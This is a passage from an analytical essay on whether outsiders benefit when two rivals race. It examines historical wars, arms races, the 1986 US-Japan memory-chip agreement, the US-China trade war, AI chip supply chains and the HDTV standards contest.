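The war between Byzantium and Persia from 602 to 628 shows exhaustion in more detail than a table of centuries can. Persian armies conquered Syria, Palestine and Egypt before the emperor Heraclius carried the war into Mesopotamia. A coup then overthrew the Persian king, and his successor made peace and agreed to return the conquered provinces. Several short-lived rulers followed. Within about ten years Arab armies had defeated both empires in major battles. They went on to conquer all of Persia and to take Syria and Egypt from Byzantium.

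Historians dispute how much of this the long war caused. Some stress the exhaustion of the two treasuries and armies. Others give more weight to quarrels between the Persian crown and its great noble families, or to the new unity that Islam brought to Arabia. Exhaustion was probably not the only cause, since both empires had fought the same war, yet Persia disappeared while Byzantium lasted another eight centuries.

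In China, the Nationalist government had driven the Communists into a remote corner of the north-west by 1935. Japan launched a full invasion in 1937, and within months the Nationalists lost many of their best troops, along with the coastal cities that supplied much of their revenue. The Communists built up bases behind Japanese lines. Their party grew from around 40,000 members in 1937 to more than a million in 1945, and by 1949 they controlled the mainland.

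This case probably passes the counterfactual test, since it is hard to see how the Communists would have recovered so quickly without the Japanese invasion. But they were formally allied with the Nationalists against Japan and did some of the fighting, though how much is still disputed. Historians also disagree about whether the Nationalists had already lost by 1945 or threw away a winnable civil war through inflation, corruption and military mistakes. The Communists also benefited from what outsiders did, since the United States did most to defeat Japan and the Soviet occupation of Manchuria gave them a foothold there.

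Both wars are famous because a third force won, so they are poor evidence of how often this happens. Even if it happened in only one rivalry out of twenty, there could be enough examples to fill a book. A fair count would cover every serious rivalry between two powers and what became of the states around them. It would include the many cases in which one rival won outright, the two made peace, or the neighbours suffered along with the fighters.

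Motin (2024), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, comes closer to a fair count because he chose his cases by the number of great powers, not by who won. He found three long periods with exactly three great powers. Over those periods, which total 174 years, there were nine "central wars" (intense wars that involved most of the great powers and could threaten their survival), or one every 19 years. He puts the rate at one every 35 years with two great powers and one every 39 years with more than three, although a larger dataset of his gives 31 and 85 years respectively.

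The three systems ended quite differently:

- **The eastern Mediterranean, 281–202 BC.** Egypt, the Seleucid Empire and Macedon fought over the remains of Alexander's empire. When revolt and a disputed court crippled Egypt, the other two agreed in secret to divide its territory. Egypt and several Greek cities appealed to Rome, which intervened against both attackers and ended the system.
- **China's Three Kingdoms, AD 214–264.** Wei had about 35 million people, compared with about nine and a half million in Wu and five and a half million in Shu. Shu wore itself out in repeated attacks on Wei, which then conquered it. Wu fell in 280.
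- **Northern and southern China, 535–577.** Western Wei, later called Northern Zhou, began as the weakest of the three, with about seven million people. It reformed its army, seized land from its southern neighbour Liang after a revolt there, and finally conquered its eastern rival, which had started with about 20 million.

Rome, an outsider, ended the first system, but it had only just finished a long war against Carthage, so it was hardly a rested bystander. In the second, the Three Kingdoms, exhaustion helped the strongest power, which came out on top. In the third, the weakest power, Northern Zhou, came out on top. It benefited from other states' troubles, but it rose through reform, conquest and a good deal of fighting.

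Motin expected the two weaker powers to side against the strongest, and in the first two systems they mostly did. In the third there was no open alliance, though both weaker powers fought the strongest more often than they fought each other. He also found that when one power began to collapse, the other two rushed to seize its territory. The second-strongest power started seven of the nine wars and the weakest started none.

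He explains the weakest power's caution with arithmetic. The three powers start with strengths of 9, 6 and 3. If the weaker two defeat the strongest and share its resources in proportion to their strength, they end up with 12 and 6. The weakest has doubled its strength without overtaking anyone, and it now faces a single rival twice as strong, so it may be in more danger than before. It would often do better if both rivals survived.

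### Races that ended without a fight

In all these wars the rivals destroyed each other's armies and took each other's land. A race without a war usually adds to what each side has, because each builds things it would not otherwise have built. The naval race between Britain and Germany shows how this affects third parties.

*Strategy and Arms Races* (Echevarria, 2015) traces the naval race to 1889, when Britain announced that its navy would match any two others combined. Britain hoped to discourage competitors, but France and Russia increased their spending, and Japan and the United States also built modern fleets, partly for prestige. Admiral Tirpitz of Germany later set out to build two large warships for every three British ones, hoping that the risk to the British fleet would force Britain to share power.

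By mid-1913 Britain had won the race, with 29 dreadnoughts, the most advanced battleships of the time, to Germany's 17. British alliances had freed ships from other seas, and Germany was spending more on its army. The race had left most of the bystanders further behind. Between 1906 and 1913 Germany rose from fifth to second among the world's navies in the annual *Jane's Fighting Ships*, while the United States fell from second to third and France from third to joint fourth.

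Britain and Germany suffered their heavy losses in the war that began in 1914, which cost them far more than the ships had. If the naval race made that war more likely, it helped the United States indirectly. Many historians think that fear of falling behind in armaments pushed Germany towards war. Echevarria disagrees and treats the arms build-up mainly as a product of the great powers' attempts to deter and intimidate one another. Whether such races lead to war matters a great deal to a bystander, since a race that stays peaceful does little to exhaust the rivals.

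The same distinction applies to AI. Companies and governments that race spend heavily on chips, power supplies and trained people, but they keep most of what they buy, at least until it becomes obsolete. Tullock's model treats all the spending as lost, so it probably overstates how far such a race weakens the racers relative to everyone else. A war over Taiwan or a financial crash could weaken them more than the spending does.

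### Did Japan win the Cold War?

The Cold War lasted more than forty years without a direct war between its two main rivals, and when it ended, many Americans thought a bystander had come out ahead. People usually credit Paul Tsongas, a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination in 1992, with the joke that Mallon gives as "The Cold War is over. Japan won." But Tsongas's campaign text, *A Call to Economic Arms*, attributes a version of it to an unnamed observer. Tsongas compared the superpowers to muscle-bound weightlifters who now had to run a long-distance race, and wrote that smaller, quicker nations had "devoted themselves to business" while the superpowers confronted each other.

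Japan certainly gained, rising from the world's sixth-largest economy in 1960 to the second-largest in 1968, according to Statistics Times' *GDP of Japan*. In 1994 it produced 17.9 per cent of world output at market exchange rates. Tsongas complained that allies had grown rich under American military protection, and Japan did spend comparatively little on defence.

But the market figures reflected a strong yen as well as real production. EAC-PM's *The World in PPP* (2026), from the Indian prime minister's economic advisers, adjusts for what money buys in each country. On that measure, Japan was a distant second even at the time of its supposed victory, with 8.2 per cent of the world economy in 1992 compared with about 20 per cent for the United States.

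Japan's economy then slipped down the world rankings. China passed it in 2010 and Germany in 2023, according to DW. By 2025, Japan's share of world output at market rates had dropped to 3.65 per cent. It still ranks fourth in 2026, but The Express Tribune's *India expected to overtake Japan as world's 4th largest economy in 2027* (2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund expects it to lose that place in 2027. Japan gained a great deal during the Cold War, but it never overtook the United States and could never decide matters for the rest of the world.

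Many observers had expected more because Japan was so strong in consumer electronics and semiconductors. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks they relied on a mistaken theory, in which the country that first masters the leading new industries becomes the next great power. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, which the IMF (2024) reviewed, he argues that what counts is how quickly a whole economy adopts technologies with many uses. A bystander may therefore overtake the racers in a few products without becoming a greater power than they are.

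It is also doubtful that the arms race itself wore out the Soviet Union. George Kennan, the American diplomat whose 1947 article helped found the policy of containing Soviet power, called the claim that the Republicans had won the Cold War "intrinsically silly". In Deseret News' *Neither major party can claim credit for ending the Cold War* (1992), he wrote that no country has that much influence over events inside another great power. Tsongas gave containment more credit, for buying time, but he too thought that communism had failed for internal reasons. If they were right, the Soviet Union might have declined without any race, and its fall is weak evidence that such races exhaust rivals.

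The United States came out of the contest as the strongest state in the world. Any relative decline came later and mostly reflected China's growth. By EAC-PM's figures, China's share of the world economy rose from 4 per cent in 1992 to about a fifth in 2025, compared with 14.6 per cent for the United States. American courtship of China in the 1970s and 1980s may have helped to start that rise, but most of it came after the Soviet Union collapsed.

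## How restrictions between two rivals open markets to a third country

Many of the Americans who thought Japan had won the Cold War were thinking of its chip makers. But in memory chips, Japan was racing the United States, and their trade dispute in the 1980s helped a new bystander, South Korea. South Korea had almost none of the market when the dispute began and led the world by 1999.

A third country can gain from a rivalry even if neither rival is exhausted. When two rivals limit each other's sales through tariffs, quotas or minimum prices, supply falls or prices rise. A third country that the limits don't cover can then sell more and charge more, if it makes a close substitute and has spare capacity or can build it quickly.

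The outsider's gain ends when the restrictions do, unless it has used its profits to catch up. Suppose a chip sells for $2 and a newcomer spends $2.50 making one, losing 50 cents on every sale. If a dispute between its larger rivals pushes the price up to $3, it earns 50 cents instead and can stay in business long enough to improve. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow found that the unit cost of memory chips fell by about 20 per cent each time cumulative output doubled (cited in Bown, 2020, *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War*). At that rate, the newcomer's cost falls to $2 after one doubling and $1.60 after two. The price can then return to $2 without driving it out.

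The outsider's gain also depends on the kind of restriction. If one rival taxes the other's goods, the outsider gets a better price in that market, but the taxed rival may send its surplus elsewhere and lower prices there. A minimum price that applies everywhere prevents this, and the United States tried to get one in 1986.

### The memory-chip agreement of 1986

The dispute was mainly about DRAMs, the chips that hold the data a computer is working on. They are standardized, so buyers can easily replace one maker's chips with another's. According to Irwin's *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (1996), the American share of the DRAM market fell from 70 to 20 per cent between 1978 and 1986, while Japan's rose from under 30 to about 75 per cent. Japanese firms had easier access to capital, and their chips were better. When Hewlett-Packard tested chips from six makers in 1980, the best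 American firm's chips had six times as many errors as the worst Japanese firm's.

Then the computer market slowed. Chip prices collapsed in 1985 and the memory market shrank by 60 per cent. Of the American firms that sold DRAMs to other companies, only Texas Instruments and Micron stayed in the business. Micron, a small firm in Idaho, accused Japanese exporters of dumping, which means selling abroad at unfairly low prices. The US government opened a second case. Irwin doubts that Japan was trying to drive anyone out, because Japanese firms were also losing money and falling demand explained three-quarters of the American firms' lost revenue. But the cases were likely to result in stiff import duties, and Japan signed an agreement to avoid them.

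Irwin (1996), in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, describes the semiconductor agreement between the United States and Japan. Each Japanese exporter reported its costs to the US Commerce Department, which set a minimum price for that firm every quarter. Japan also agreed to monitor its firms' export prices in other countries. A secret letter recorded the American industry's expectation that foreign firms would have slightly more than 20 per cent of Japan's chip market within five years, up from 8.5 per cent in mid-1986. Their share reached 20.2 per cent at the end of 1992.

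Japan's trade ministry had no legal power to set prices, so it pressed firms to produce less. At first many firms evaded this pressure. Traders bought cheap chips in Asia and smuggled them into the United States from Canada and Mexico, and a car boot could hold about 25,000 of them. In April 1987 President Reagan put 100 per cent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods, and the firms complied.

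DRAM prices normally drop quickly once a chip has been on sale for a while. But the price of the 256K chip, then a common type, rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988. Booming demand for computers and the cut in Japanese output both contributed. The price floors can't have caused the rise by themselves, because they also covered EPROMs, another type of memory chip, and EPROM prices did not jump. American firms had never stopped making EPROMs, and Japan's share of that market was much smaller. The jump in DRAM prices therefore seems to have depended on Japanese firms having most of the market and cutting output together.

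Japanese memory makers were the first to profit from the price floor. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, found that the floor guaranteed above-normal profits to memory makers, and that Japanese firms held about 90 per cent of the market. The floor did not apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers also got cheaper chips than their foreign competitors. In his view it harmed American industry more than Japanese industry, partly because it made no allowance for the learning curve. Chip makers can have good reason to sell a new chip below its current cost, because the cost falls as they make more, but a floor based on current costs prevents this.

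The largest early gains from the restriction went to the Japanese firms it was meant to restrain. They made $1.2 billion on one newer type of DRAM in 1988 alone, according to market analysts whom Irwin cites. He also reports a rough calculation by two other economists, in which foreign producers gained $835 million, American producers gained $260 million and buyers lost $1.2 billion.

### How much South Korea owed to the agreement

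South Korea's share of world DRAM sales rose from 3 per cent in 1987 to nearly 19 per cent in 1991, while Japan's fell from nearly 80 to 57 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A New Force in Chip Wars*. By 1996 each country had about 40 per cent. Samsung became the largest DRAM maker in 1992, and South Korea passed Japan in memory chips overall in 1999.

The gains also show up in American imports of all kinds of chips. Bown puts South Korea's share at roughly 8 per cent in 1988, 15 per cent in 1989 and 16 to 18 per cent from 1995 to 2000, though a change in customs categories makes the rise between 1988 and 1989 uncertain. Taiwan followed more slowly, with its chip exports to the United States growing nearly fivefold between 1989 and 1997 to reach 9 per cent of American chip imports.

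The best reason to credit the agreement is that its price floor stopped the leaders from undercutting newcomers. Shin (2015), in *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity*, explains that leaders in industries with expensive factories typically cut prices when a newcomer arrives. Japanese firms allegedly did so in the mid-1980s, when Korean companies began to ship their first DRAMs. The price floor brought Japanese producers an estimated $3–4 billion in windfall profits, but it also gave Korean and Taiwanese firms what Shin calls "respites", in which they could recover their early investments and keep building.

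But Samsung decided to make DRAMs in 1983 and sold its first in 1984, two years before the agreement. Korean firms also kept gaining after the United States and Japan dropped the price floors in 1991. American firms that had left the business could have charged the same high prices, yet none came back. Several founded a joint venture called U.S. Memories in 1989, but it collapsed within a year because it could not raise enough money. Korean firms used the opening because they were already investing and were willing to continue.

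Between 1987 and 1992 Samsung's chip division spent almost 40 per cent of its revenue on plant and equipment, about twice the industry average. It also moved early to larger silicon wafers, the discs on which manufacturers make chips. A plant for 8-inch wafers normally cost 1.4 times as much per wafer as a plant for 6-inch wafers, but each wafer yielded 1.8 times the output. Samsung paid only 1.2 times as much because it bought during a recession, when equipment makers were offering discounts. Its investment per unit of output was therefore a third lower than with 6-inch wafers. Samsung also invested 13 trillion won in DRAM production from 1998 to 2001, starting during the slump of the late 1990s, according to KED Global's *Samsung prepares for DRAM upturn with bold investment*. This later spending helps explain why Samsung stayed ahead, but it was already the leader by then, so the spending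 doesn't explain how it caught up.

The Korean state mattered less than people often assume. In the early 1980s a government research institute advised that a chip industry needed a population of over 100 million and an income of more than $10,000 a head, which in East Asia only Japan had. The government later backed the industry with tax breaks and loans, and paid more than half of a joint research budget of about $360 million for 1986 to 1993. But Samsung alone planned to invest $1.3 billion in chip production in 1992. Shin gives more weight to the structure of the chaebols, Korea's family-controlled business groups, which could fund chips for years with money from their other businesses.

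The effects of the agreement are harder to separate from those of the strong yen. The yen nearly doubled against the dollar between 1985 and 1988, which raised the dollar cost of making chips in Japan and would have helped Korean exporters even without the agreement. It probably raised the price floors too, since the Commerce Department based them on Japanese costs. But a strong yen should have reduced Japanese firms' profits, and in 1988 those profits were enormous, so the yen can't be the main reason for the high prices that Korean firms enjoyed.

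Korean firms also got help from American and Japanese firms. Samsung licensed its first DRAM technology from Micron. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan lists the price floors among the causes of Japan's defeat, but it also mentions the technology that Korean firms bought from Japan and the United States and the Japanese engineers they hired at high salaries. Samsung alone reportedly had several hundred of these engineers at one time. Meanwhile, Japanese firms had started to see DRAMs as a low-margin commodity and were moving money into custom chips.

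The agreement therefore probably brought South Korea's rise forward by some years without being its main cause. The case passes the counterfactual test for a bystander gaining, but it is doubtful as an example of overtaking, because Samsung might well have passed its Japanese rivals anyway, only later and after heavier losses. The dispute had even less to do with Taiwan's rise. Taiwan's most important chip firm, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), started in 1987 with $100 million from the government and a new business model, making chips that other companies had designed.

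South Korean chipmakers' success soon made them targets of American trade action too. In 1992 Micron accused them of dumping, and the Commerce Department announced a preliminary duty of 87 per cent on Samsung's chips. South Korea offered to sign an agreement like Japan's, but Micron opposed it because it expected to do better under high duties. The final rate for Samsung was 0.74 per cent. Taiwanese firms fared worse, paying duties of more than 90 per cent on one kind of memory chip until 2002.

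### What the US–China trade war did for other exporters

The tariffs that the United States and China imposed on each other in 2018 and 2019 are a better test of how often bystanders gain than any single industry, because they covered about $450 billion of trade in thousands of products, and every other exporting country was a potential bystander.

Pablo Fajgelbaum, Pinelopi Goldberg and three other economists studied the 48 largest exporters other than the United States, China and the oil producers. They matched the tariff changes to each country's exports by product and destination from 2014 to 2019, then compared export growth between products with large tariff increases and those with small increases or none. The bystanders' exports of taxed products grew by 6.7 per cent more, on average, than their exports of untaxed ones, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *In U.S.-China Trade War,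 Bystander Countries Increase Exports*.

Third countries sold more to the United States, as expected, and about the same to China. More surprisingly, they also sold more to the rest of the world. If a country had only redirected its goods to American buyers, its other customers would have received less. Fajgelbaum and his colleagues conclude that many exporters expanded production and that their unit costs fell as output grew, making them more competitive everywhere. This is the same effect as the newcomer's learning curve, though here economies of scale may explain much of the fall in costs.

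The results for individual countries varied widely around the average. NBER's *How the US-China Trade War Affected the Rest of the World* (2022), which summarises an earlier version of the study, reports a statistically significant increase in exports for 19 of the 48 countries, a significant decrease for one and no clear effect for the other 28. Vietnam, Thailand, South Korea and Mexico did especially well. Spain sold more to the United States but less elsewhere. South Africa and the Philippines sold less both to the United States and elsewhere.

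Countries did well if their goods could replace Chinese or American ones, and badly if their goods were used together with the taxed goods, since demand for both then fell. Countries with more trade agreements and more foreign investment also gained more. In this study, a country's specialisation before the tariffs explained little of the variation. Dang, Krishna and Zhao's *Winners and Losers from the US-China Trade War* reached a different result from quarterly data on American imports: countries that already had a comparative advantage in a product gained more from the tariffs on China. The findings may both be right, because the second study covers only sales to the United States, where established exporters have a head start.

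These are moderate gains over a short period. The comparison between taxed and untaxed products also does not capture anything that affected both, such as slower growth in the world economy. Some of the extra exports may have been Chinese goods that passed through a third country with little work done there.

The gains also depend on the rivals restricting only each other. *Leveraging US Commercial Adjustments* (2026) finds that under broader American tariffs, the overall loss of trade outweighs the shift to other suppliers. Some exporters still benefit, and trade with South Asia rises by 19.1 per cent. But imports from alternative suppliers rise by only 1.6 per cent for intermediate goods and 0.9 per cent for capital goods. Most chips and servers belong to these categories, and buyers take much longer to replace a chip supplier than a sweatshirt supplier.

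### Export controls that reach the bystander

China seems to have understood this in 2018. Bown points out that China's long list of retaliatory tariffs left out integrated circuits and the machines that make them. The United States was able to be more aggressive, and in 2019 it restricted sales of American chips to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker.

When the United States restricted chip sales to Huawei, the company at first bought from Taiwan and South Korea instead, as the mechanism predicts, and American firms lost the business. But those suppliers relied on American design software and manufacturing equipment, and Washington threatened to cut them off from both if they kept selling to Huawei. It later placed similar limits on sales to China's own large chip makers. In 1986, by contrast, the United States had restrained Japan and left Korean firms free to fill the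 gap.

Controls of this kind leave Chinese suppliers in the market, because Washington can't simply order them to stop selling. They have a huge home market, since China was already buying more than half of the world's chips by 2012, and their government wants local firms to supply much more of it. But the controls also hold them back by denying them the best equipment. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* (2026) describes leading-edge chips as the thing China lacks most and says that the shortage has slowed its training of frontier models. So American export controls appear to have opened the Chinese market mainly to Chinese suppliers, and more in ordinary chips than in the most advanced ones. The protected market then benefits one of the two rivals, much as the restrictions on Japan's chip makers gave those firms windfall profits.

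### Who earns from the AI chip shortage

Third countries are nevertheless making a great deal of money from AI chips in 2026 for another reason, the soaring price of DRAM. Money Today (2026), a South Korean newspaper, reported in August that higher prices had lifted memory makers' profits to hundreds of trillions of won (a hundred trillion won is roughly $70 billion). Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, expects the average price to approach $2 per gigabit by 2027, double its peak in the 2018 cloud-computing boom, and says that long-term contracts are locking in the makers' pricing power. The two largest beneficiaries, SK hynix and Samsung, are both Korean. SK hynix overtook Samsung as the top DRAM maker in 2025, helped by an exclusive deal to supply Nvidia, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Thanks, Nvidia* (2025).

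The main cause of this boom is demand, not restrictions between the United States and China. Counterpoint attributes the high prices to fierce competition among cloud companies, which seem determined to keep building whatever it costs. These suppliers profit because they sell what the competitors need, and they would probably do nearly as well if the race involved only American firms. The case that they gain from the rivalry between the two states is weaker.

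High prices also make the suppliers' own position less secure. Money Today's opinion piece warns that these prices give latecomers the money they need to enter the market and expand. The obvious latecomers today are Chinese firms, such as the DRAM maker CXMT. Korean firms are now where Japanese firms were in 1988, earning record profits while the same high prices keep a newcomer in business.

### Whether a supplier could become decisive

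The Korean firms of the 1980s reinvested their profits in the product the two rivals were fighting over. A memory maker that wanted to overtake the leaders in AI would have to enter a different business, where it would compete with its best customers. Memory profits on this scale could fund the move, since they are comparable to all American private investment in AI in 2024. But the company would also need researchers, experience in training large models and a great many processors made by other companies.

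Controlling a bottleneck looks more promising for a third country. TSMC makes the vast majority of the world's most advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and Japan produces roughly 90 per cent of certain essential chemicals. Any of the three could seriously delay both rivals, which is one reason both want allies along the supply chain.

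However, using that power through an embargo would immediately hurt Taiwan too, because chips made up nearly a third of its goods exports in 2019. Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, define economic power as the capacity to harm another country more than oneself by ending trade with it. They modelled 80 economies with 50 industries each and simulated ending trade between each of the 3,160 pairs in turn. In the median pair, one side lost more than four times as much as the other, relative to its size. In the model, the United States was stronger than all 79 of its partners, and China was stronger than all but one.

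The model may understate what a monopolist can do. It has only fifty industries, too few to distinguish ASML's machines from ordinary machinery. It also assumes that buyers can replace part of what they lose by turning to other suppliers, but ASML's best machines have no other supplier. However, the model covers only the short run, and customers build alternatives when they have more time. TSMC has committed $165 billion to plants in Arizona, and the Council on Foreign Relations expects the American share of leading-edge production to reach about 28 per cent by 2032.

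Bottleneck suppliers also depend on one another and on goods from elsewhere. TSMC needs ASML's machines, Japanese chemicals and American software. Chip makers use helium produced as a by-product of Qatari natural gas, and Iran's attempt to close the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 disrupted that trade. No supplier on the list could hold out if the United States and China acted together against it, so none is decisive in the strict sense. A supplier could still determine which racer wins by serving only one, but it may not be free to choose. TSMC stopped making chips for Huawei, one of its largest customers, when Washington demanded it.

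## How two rivals can commit to a technology that an outsider overtakes

A supplier to both racers depends on their business and often on their permission, so an outsider might do better with a technology that neither racer is pursuing. While Japan and Western Europe were competing over two high-definition television (HDTV) systems, American firms developed a different design that made both obsolete.

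### Why racers stay on the same path

If one rival invests in an approach, the other takes that as a sign that the approach works and worries about falling behind in it. Both end up with similar equipment, skills and plans that are expensive to abandon, a situation economists call lock-in.

Lock-in doesn't require anyone to be foolish. Suppose a finished product based on the established approach earns 100 if nothing better appears and 20 if something does. A new approach earns 120 if it works, which has probability p, and nothing if it fails. Either costs 60 to develop from scratch, but a racer has already spent 50 on the established one and needs only 10 more to finish it. Its expected gain from here is

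Staying: 100(1 − p) + 20p − 10 = 90 − 80p

Switching: 120p − 60

The racer should switch only if p is above 75 per cent. A newcomer, who would have to pay the full 60 for either approach, should choose the new one if p is above 50 per cent. When p is between 50 and 75 per cent, the newcomer is right to try the new approach and the racer is right to ignore it.

Rivalry widens the gap. If a racer that stops to switch also loses 20 to the other racer, it should not switch until p reaches 85 per cent.

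A pioneer can also lock itself in without a rival. Farrell and Shapiro (1992) point out in *Standard Setting in High-Definition Television* that the United States had the first colour television standard, in 1953, but its picture was worse than the European systems developed about 15 years later. A case of lock-in is therefore evidence that two-party races help outsiders only if the race made the lock-in worse.

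### Japan and Europe build for satellites

Japan's public broadcaster, NHK, began looking into HDTV after the Tokyo Olympics of 1964 and started a formal research programme in 1970. It designed the main system and divided the components among manufacturers. For example, six companies each developed some of the receiver's specialised chips and shared the designs. The resulting system, Hi-Vision, had a picture of 1,125 lines, compared with 525 for American television, and reached homes by satellite through a transmission system called MUSE.

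In 1986 Japan asked the international broadcasting standards body to adopt the Japanese format for making programmes as a world standard. The United States supported the request, but European governments blocked it. They objected that the format suited Europe's existing systems badly, and feared for their television manufacturers. The same year, European firms started a joint project, Eureka 95, to build a rival system called HD-MAC, which had 1,250 lines and also relied on satellites.

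Both systems used some digital processing but sent the picture as an analogue signal. According to Hart's *Digital Television in Europe and Japan* (1999), both sides also counted on selling programmes and equipment in North America.

*The Historical Development of HDTV*, a chapter in a 1990 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, described American manufacturers as "running a distant third in a three-way race". Japan was already broadcasting HDTV for an hour a day, while the United States did not expect to choose a standard until 1992.

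### The six-megahertz problem

An American television channel is 6 megahertz (MHz) wide. An uncompressed HDTV signal needs about 30 MHz, and MUSE needed about 9. Japan and Europe avoided the shortage of ground-based broadcast spectrum by using satellites. In *The Creation of The ATSC Standard*, Hopkins (1994), who directed the industry body that worked on the standard, explains that relying on satellites was politically impossible in the United States, where some 1,400 local stations had a great deal of influence.

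The stations weren't eager for HDTV. In one early study, transmission equipment was estimated to cost $38 million per station, more than the roughly $25 million a typical station sold for, and stations could not charge viewers for a sharper picture. But they did not want cable and satellite companies to offer HDTV without them. They also stood to lose unused channels, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator, was thinking of giving to mobile radio. In 1987 they showed MUSE in Washington, using two adjacent channels, and asked the FCC to look into HDTV. The FCC set up an advisory committee and froze the transfer of channels.

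In 1988 the FCC provisionally ruled out any new broadcast signal wider than 6 MHz. In its *First Report and Order* (1990), the FCC decided that the new service would have its own channel, while stations would keep sending the old signal on their existing channels so that people's sets would still work. The new signal therefore didn't have to be compatible with the old one, but it still had to fit within 6 MHz.

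Digital compression made this possible. A picture of 1,920 by 1,080 dots, sent 30 times a second with 24 bits per dot, takes about 1.5 billion bits a second. The standard that the United States eventually adopted carries about 19 million bits a second in a 6 MHz channel, so the encoder has to discard almost 99 per cent of the data. It mostly sends the changes from one frame to the next, and it leaves out detail that viewers would hardly notice. Compression works much better on digital signals than on analogue ones such as MUSE. To compress the picture, MUSE sent a fraction of the dots at a time and the receiver assembled them over several passes, which blurred moving objects.

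Hopkins recalls that in 1987 almost nobody expected digital broadcasting to arrive for many years. The breakthrough came from General Instrument, which made cable and satellite equipment and had no analogue HDTV system to protect. Tech Monitor reported at the time that the company filed a proposal for an all-digital system on 1 June 1990, the FCC's deadline. Three more digital proposals followed within months. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which had entered an analogue system, partnered with General Instrument, according to the Los Angeles Times' *MIT, General Instruments Merge HDTV Efforts* (1991).

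NHK entered the American contest with Narrow-MUSE, a version of MUSE compressed into 6 MHz. Hart says its engineers expected to do badly because their design had to stay compatible with the original MUSE, while the competing designs did not. In February 1993 an expert panel compared the test results and recommended dropping analogue systems. Three months later the three teams behind the four remaining digital systems agreed to combine the best parts of their designs under the name Grand Alliance.

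### How long each side took to let go

European satellite broadcasters had never liked the MAC family of standards and mostly kept to the existing standard. Britain also refused to approve more money for MAC, arguing that digital television would soon overtake it. The Independent reported that this argument did little to pacify Philips and Thomson, the Dutch and French companies leading the project, because they wanted a return on their investment. Europe gave up HD-MAC in mid-1993. Dai, Cawson and Holmes (1996) conclude that the European Commission carried on after failure had become unavoidable, though they do not think the plan was hopeless from the start.

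In February 1994 Akimasa Egawa, the head of broadcasting at Japan's Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications, said that Japan should move quickly to an all-digital system. This was still only a proposal, although the Christian Science Monitor's *Japan stumbles in high-tech TV race* (1994) reported it as a decision to abandon the analogue system. NHK and the manufacturers protested, and Egawa withdrew the proposal at once. NHK held on to MUSE until 1997, when new managers took over and became more willing to go digital.

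The order in which the American teams, Europe and Japan switched is the best evidence for lock-in. The American teams had designs and prototypes, and they switched within months. Europe had spent heavily but had hardly begun a public service, and it switched about three years after General Instrument's announcement. Japan had satellites, regular broadcasts and sets in the shops, and it took about seven years. Those with the most to lose switched last, as the sunk-cost argument predicts. With only three cases, other explanations are possible, and Europe would probably have taken longer without Britain's veto.

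The Christian Science Monitor put spending on HDTV since 1970 at well over $1 billion in Japan, $400 million in Europe and $200 million in the United States. The European figure looks too low. Homer (1993), in *Europe's television set blows a pounds 2bn fuse*, cites estimates of more than 625 million ecu (about £500 million) in public money and about £2 billion from companies. Europe may therefore have spent more than Japan. The American figure also leaves out military research on processing radar and sonar signals, which helped develop the same skills, but the Americans still appear to have spent the least on HDTV itself.

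### Did the race help the Americans?

The rivalry explains Europe's choice better than Japan's. Europe built HD-MAC because it feared Japanese domination, and it chose an approach similar to Japan's. But NHK had settled on satellites and an analogue signal years before Europe entered, so Japan would probably have been just as committed without a European rival.

The race may also have helped the United States. If Europe had accepted the Japanese studio format in 1986, manufacturers everywhere would have had more reason to build around Hi-Vision. Europe's refusal kept the question open, and the United States withdrew its own support for the format in 1989. This probably gave American engineers some time. However, the format covered how studios made programmes, not how stations sent them to homes. Agreeing on it would not have fitted MUSE into a 6 MHz channel, so the width of the channel seems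 to have mattered more than the quarrel between Japan and Europe.

American officials had not chosen that constraint to get a better technology either. Farrell and Shapiro saw it as a favour to the local stations, and one that wasted valuable spectrum. They also thought the stations' delaying tactics had unintentionally helped, because a later choice was likely to be better. As early as 1992, they suggested that Japan had won a "Pyrrhic victory". The American contest also benefited from competition among several designs, whereas Japan had picked one early.

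The United States was more a late entrant than a bystander. It had the world's most valuable television market and a regulator that organised the competition. Philips and Thomson, which lost with HD-MAC in Europe, also belonged to one of the digital teams in the American competition and shared in the winning design. A competitor that spreads its bets this way can survive a wrong choice.

### Who ended up making the sets

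Some Americans had hoped that HDTV would revive their country's television industry. In July 1995 Zenith, the last American manufacturer of television sets and a member of the Grand Alliance, agreed to sell a majority stake to LG of South Korea for $350 million. The Los Angeles Times' *TV Maker Fades to Black* noted that the sale would leave the alliance with only foreign set makers. Zenith had already moved much of its production to Mexico. LG became Zenith's sole owner in 1999.

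South Korea fits the description of an outsider better than the United States. Lee, Lim and Song (2005), in *Emerging Digital Technology as a Window of Opportunity and Technological Leapfrogging*, used interviews with research staff, newspapers and government documents to trace how Korean firms entered digital television. Japanese companies had promoted their analogue system in Seoul during the 1988 Olympics, hoping that Korea would follow them as usual. In 1990, the Korean government and several firms began a five-year joint research programme worth about $100 million. After General Instrument's demonstration, they decided to develop digital sets for the American market.

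Nobody knew which American design would win, so Korean firms backed four. Samsung worked on the one from General Instrument and MIT, LG on the one from Zenith and AT&T, and Daewoo and Hyundai on two others. Samsung deliberately hired engineers who had studied digital signals and had never worked on analogue television. But experience with analogue sets also helped, since about 60 per cent of the production process was the same. Samsung and LG had the first working chipsets in 1997 and began selling digital televisions in 1998. At the time, Japanese firms were showing sets that still needed a separate box to receive a digital signal.

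Lee and colleagues attribute Japan's delay largely to the $1.3 billion that NHK and the manufacturers had invested in analogue HDTV. Korean exports of digital televisions rose from $268 million in 2001 to $974 million in 2002, and Samsung has been the world's largest television maker since 2006. Flat screens probably contributed at least as much to this success as digital reception did.

The United States overtook Japan and Europe in transmission technology, and South Korea later overtook them in making television sets, so the country that set the standard was not the one that gained most from making the product. Neither lead became decisive. Europe also recovered quickly, and by 1996 its new digital standards for satellite and cable had international approval.

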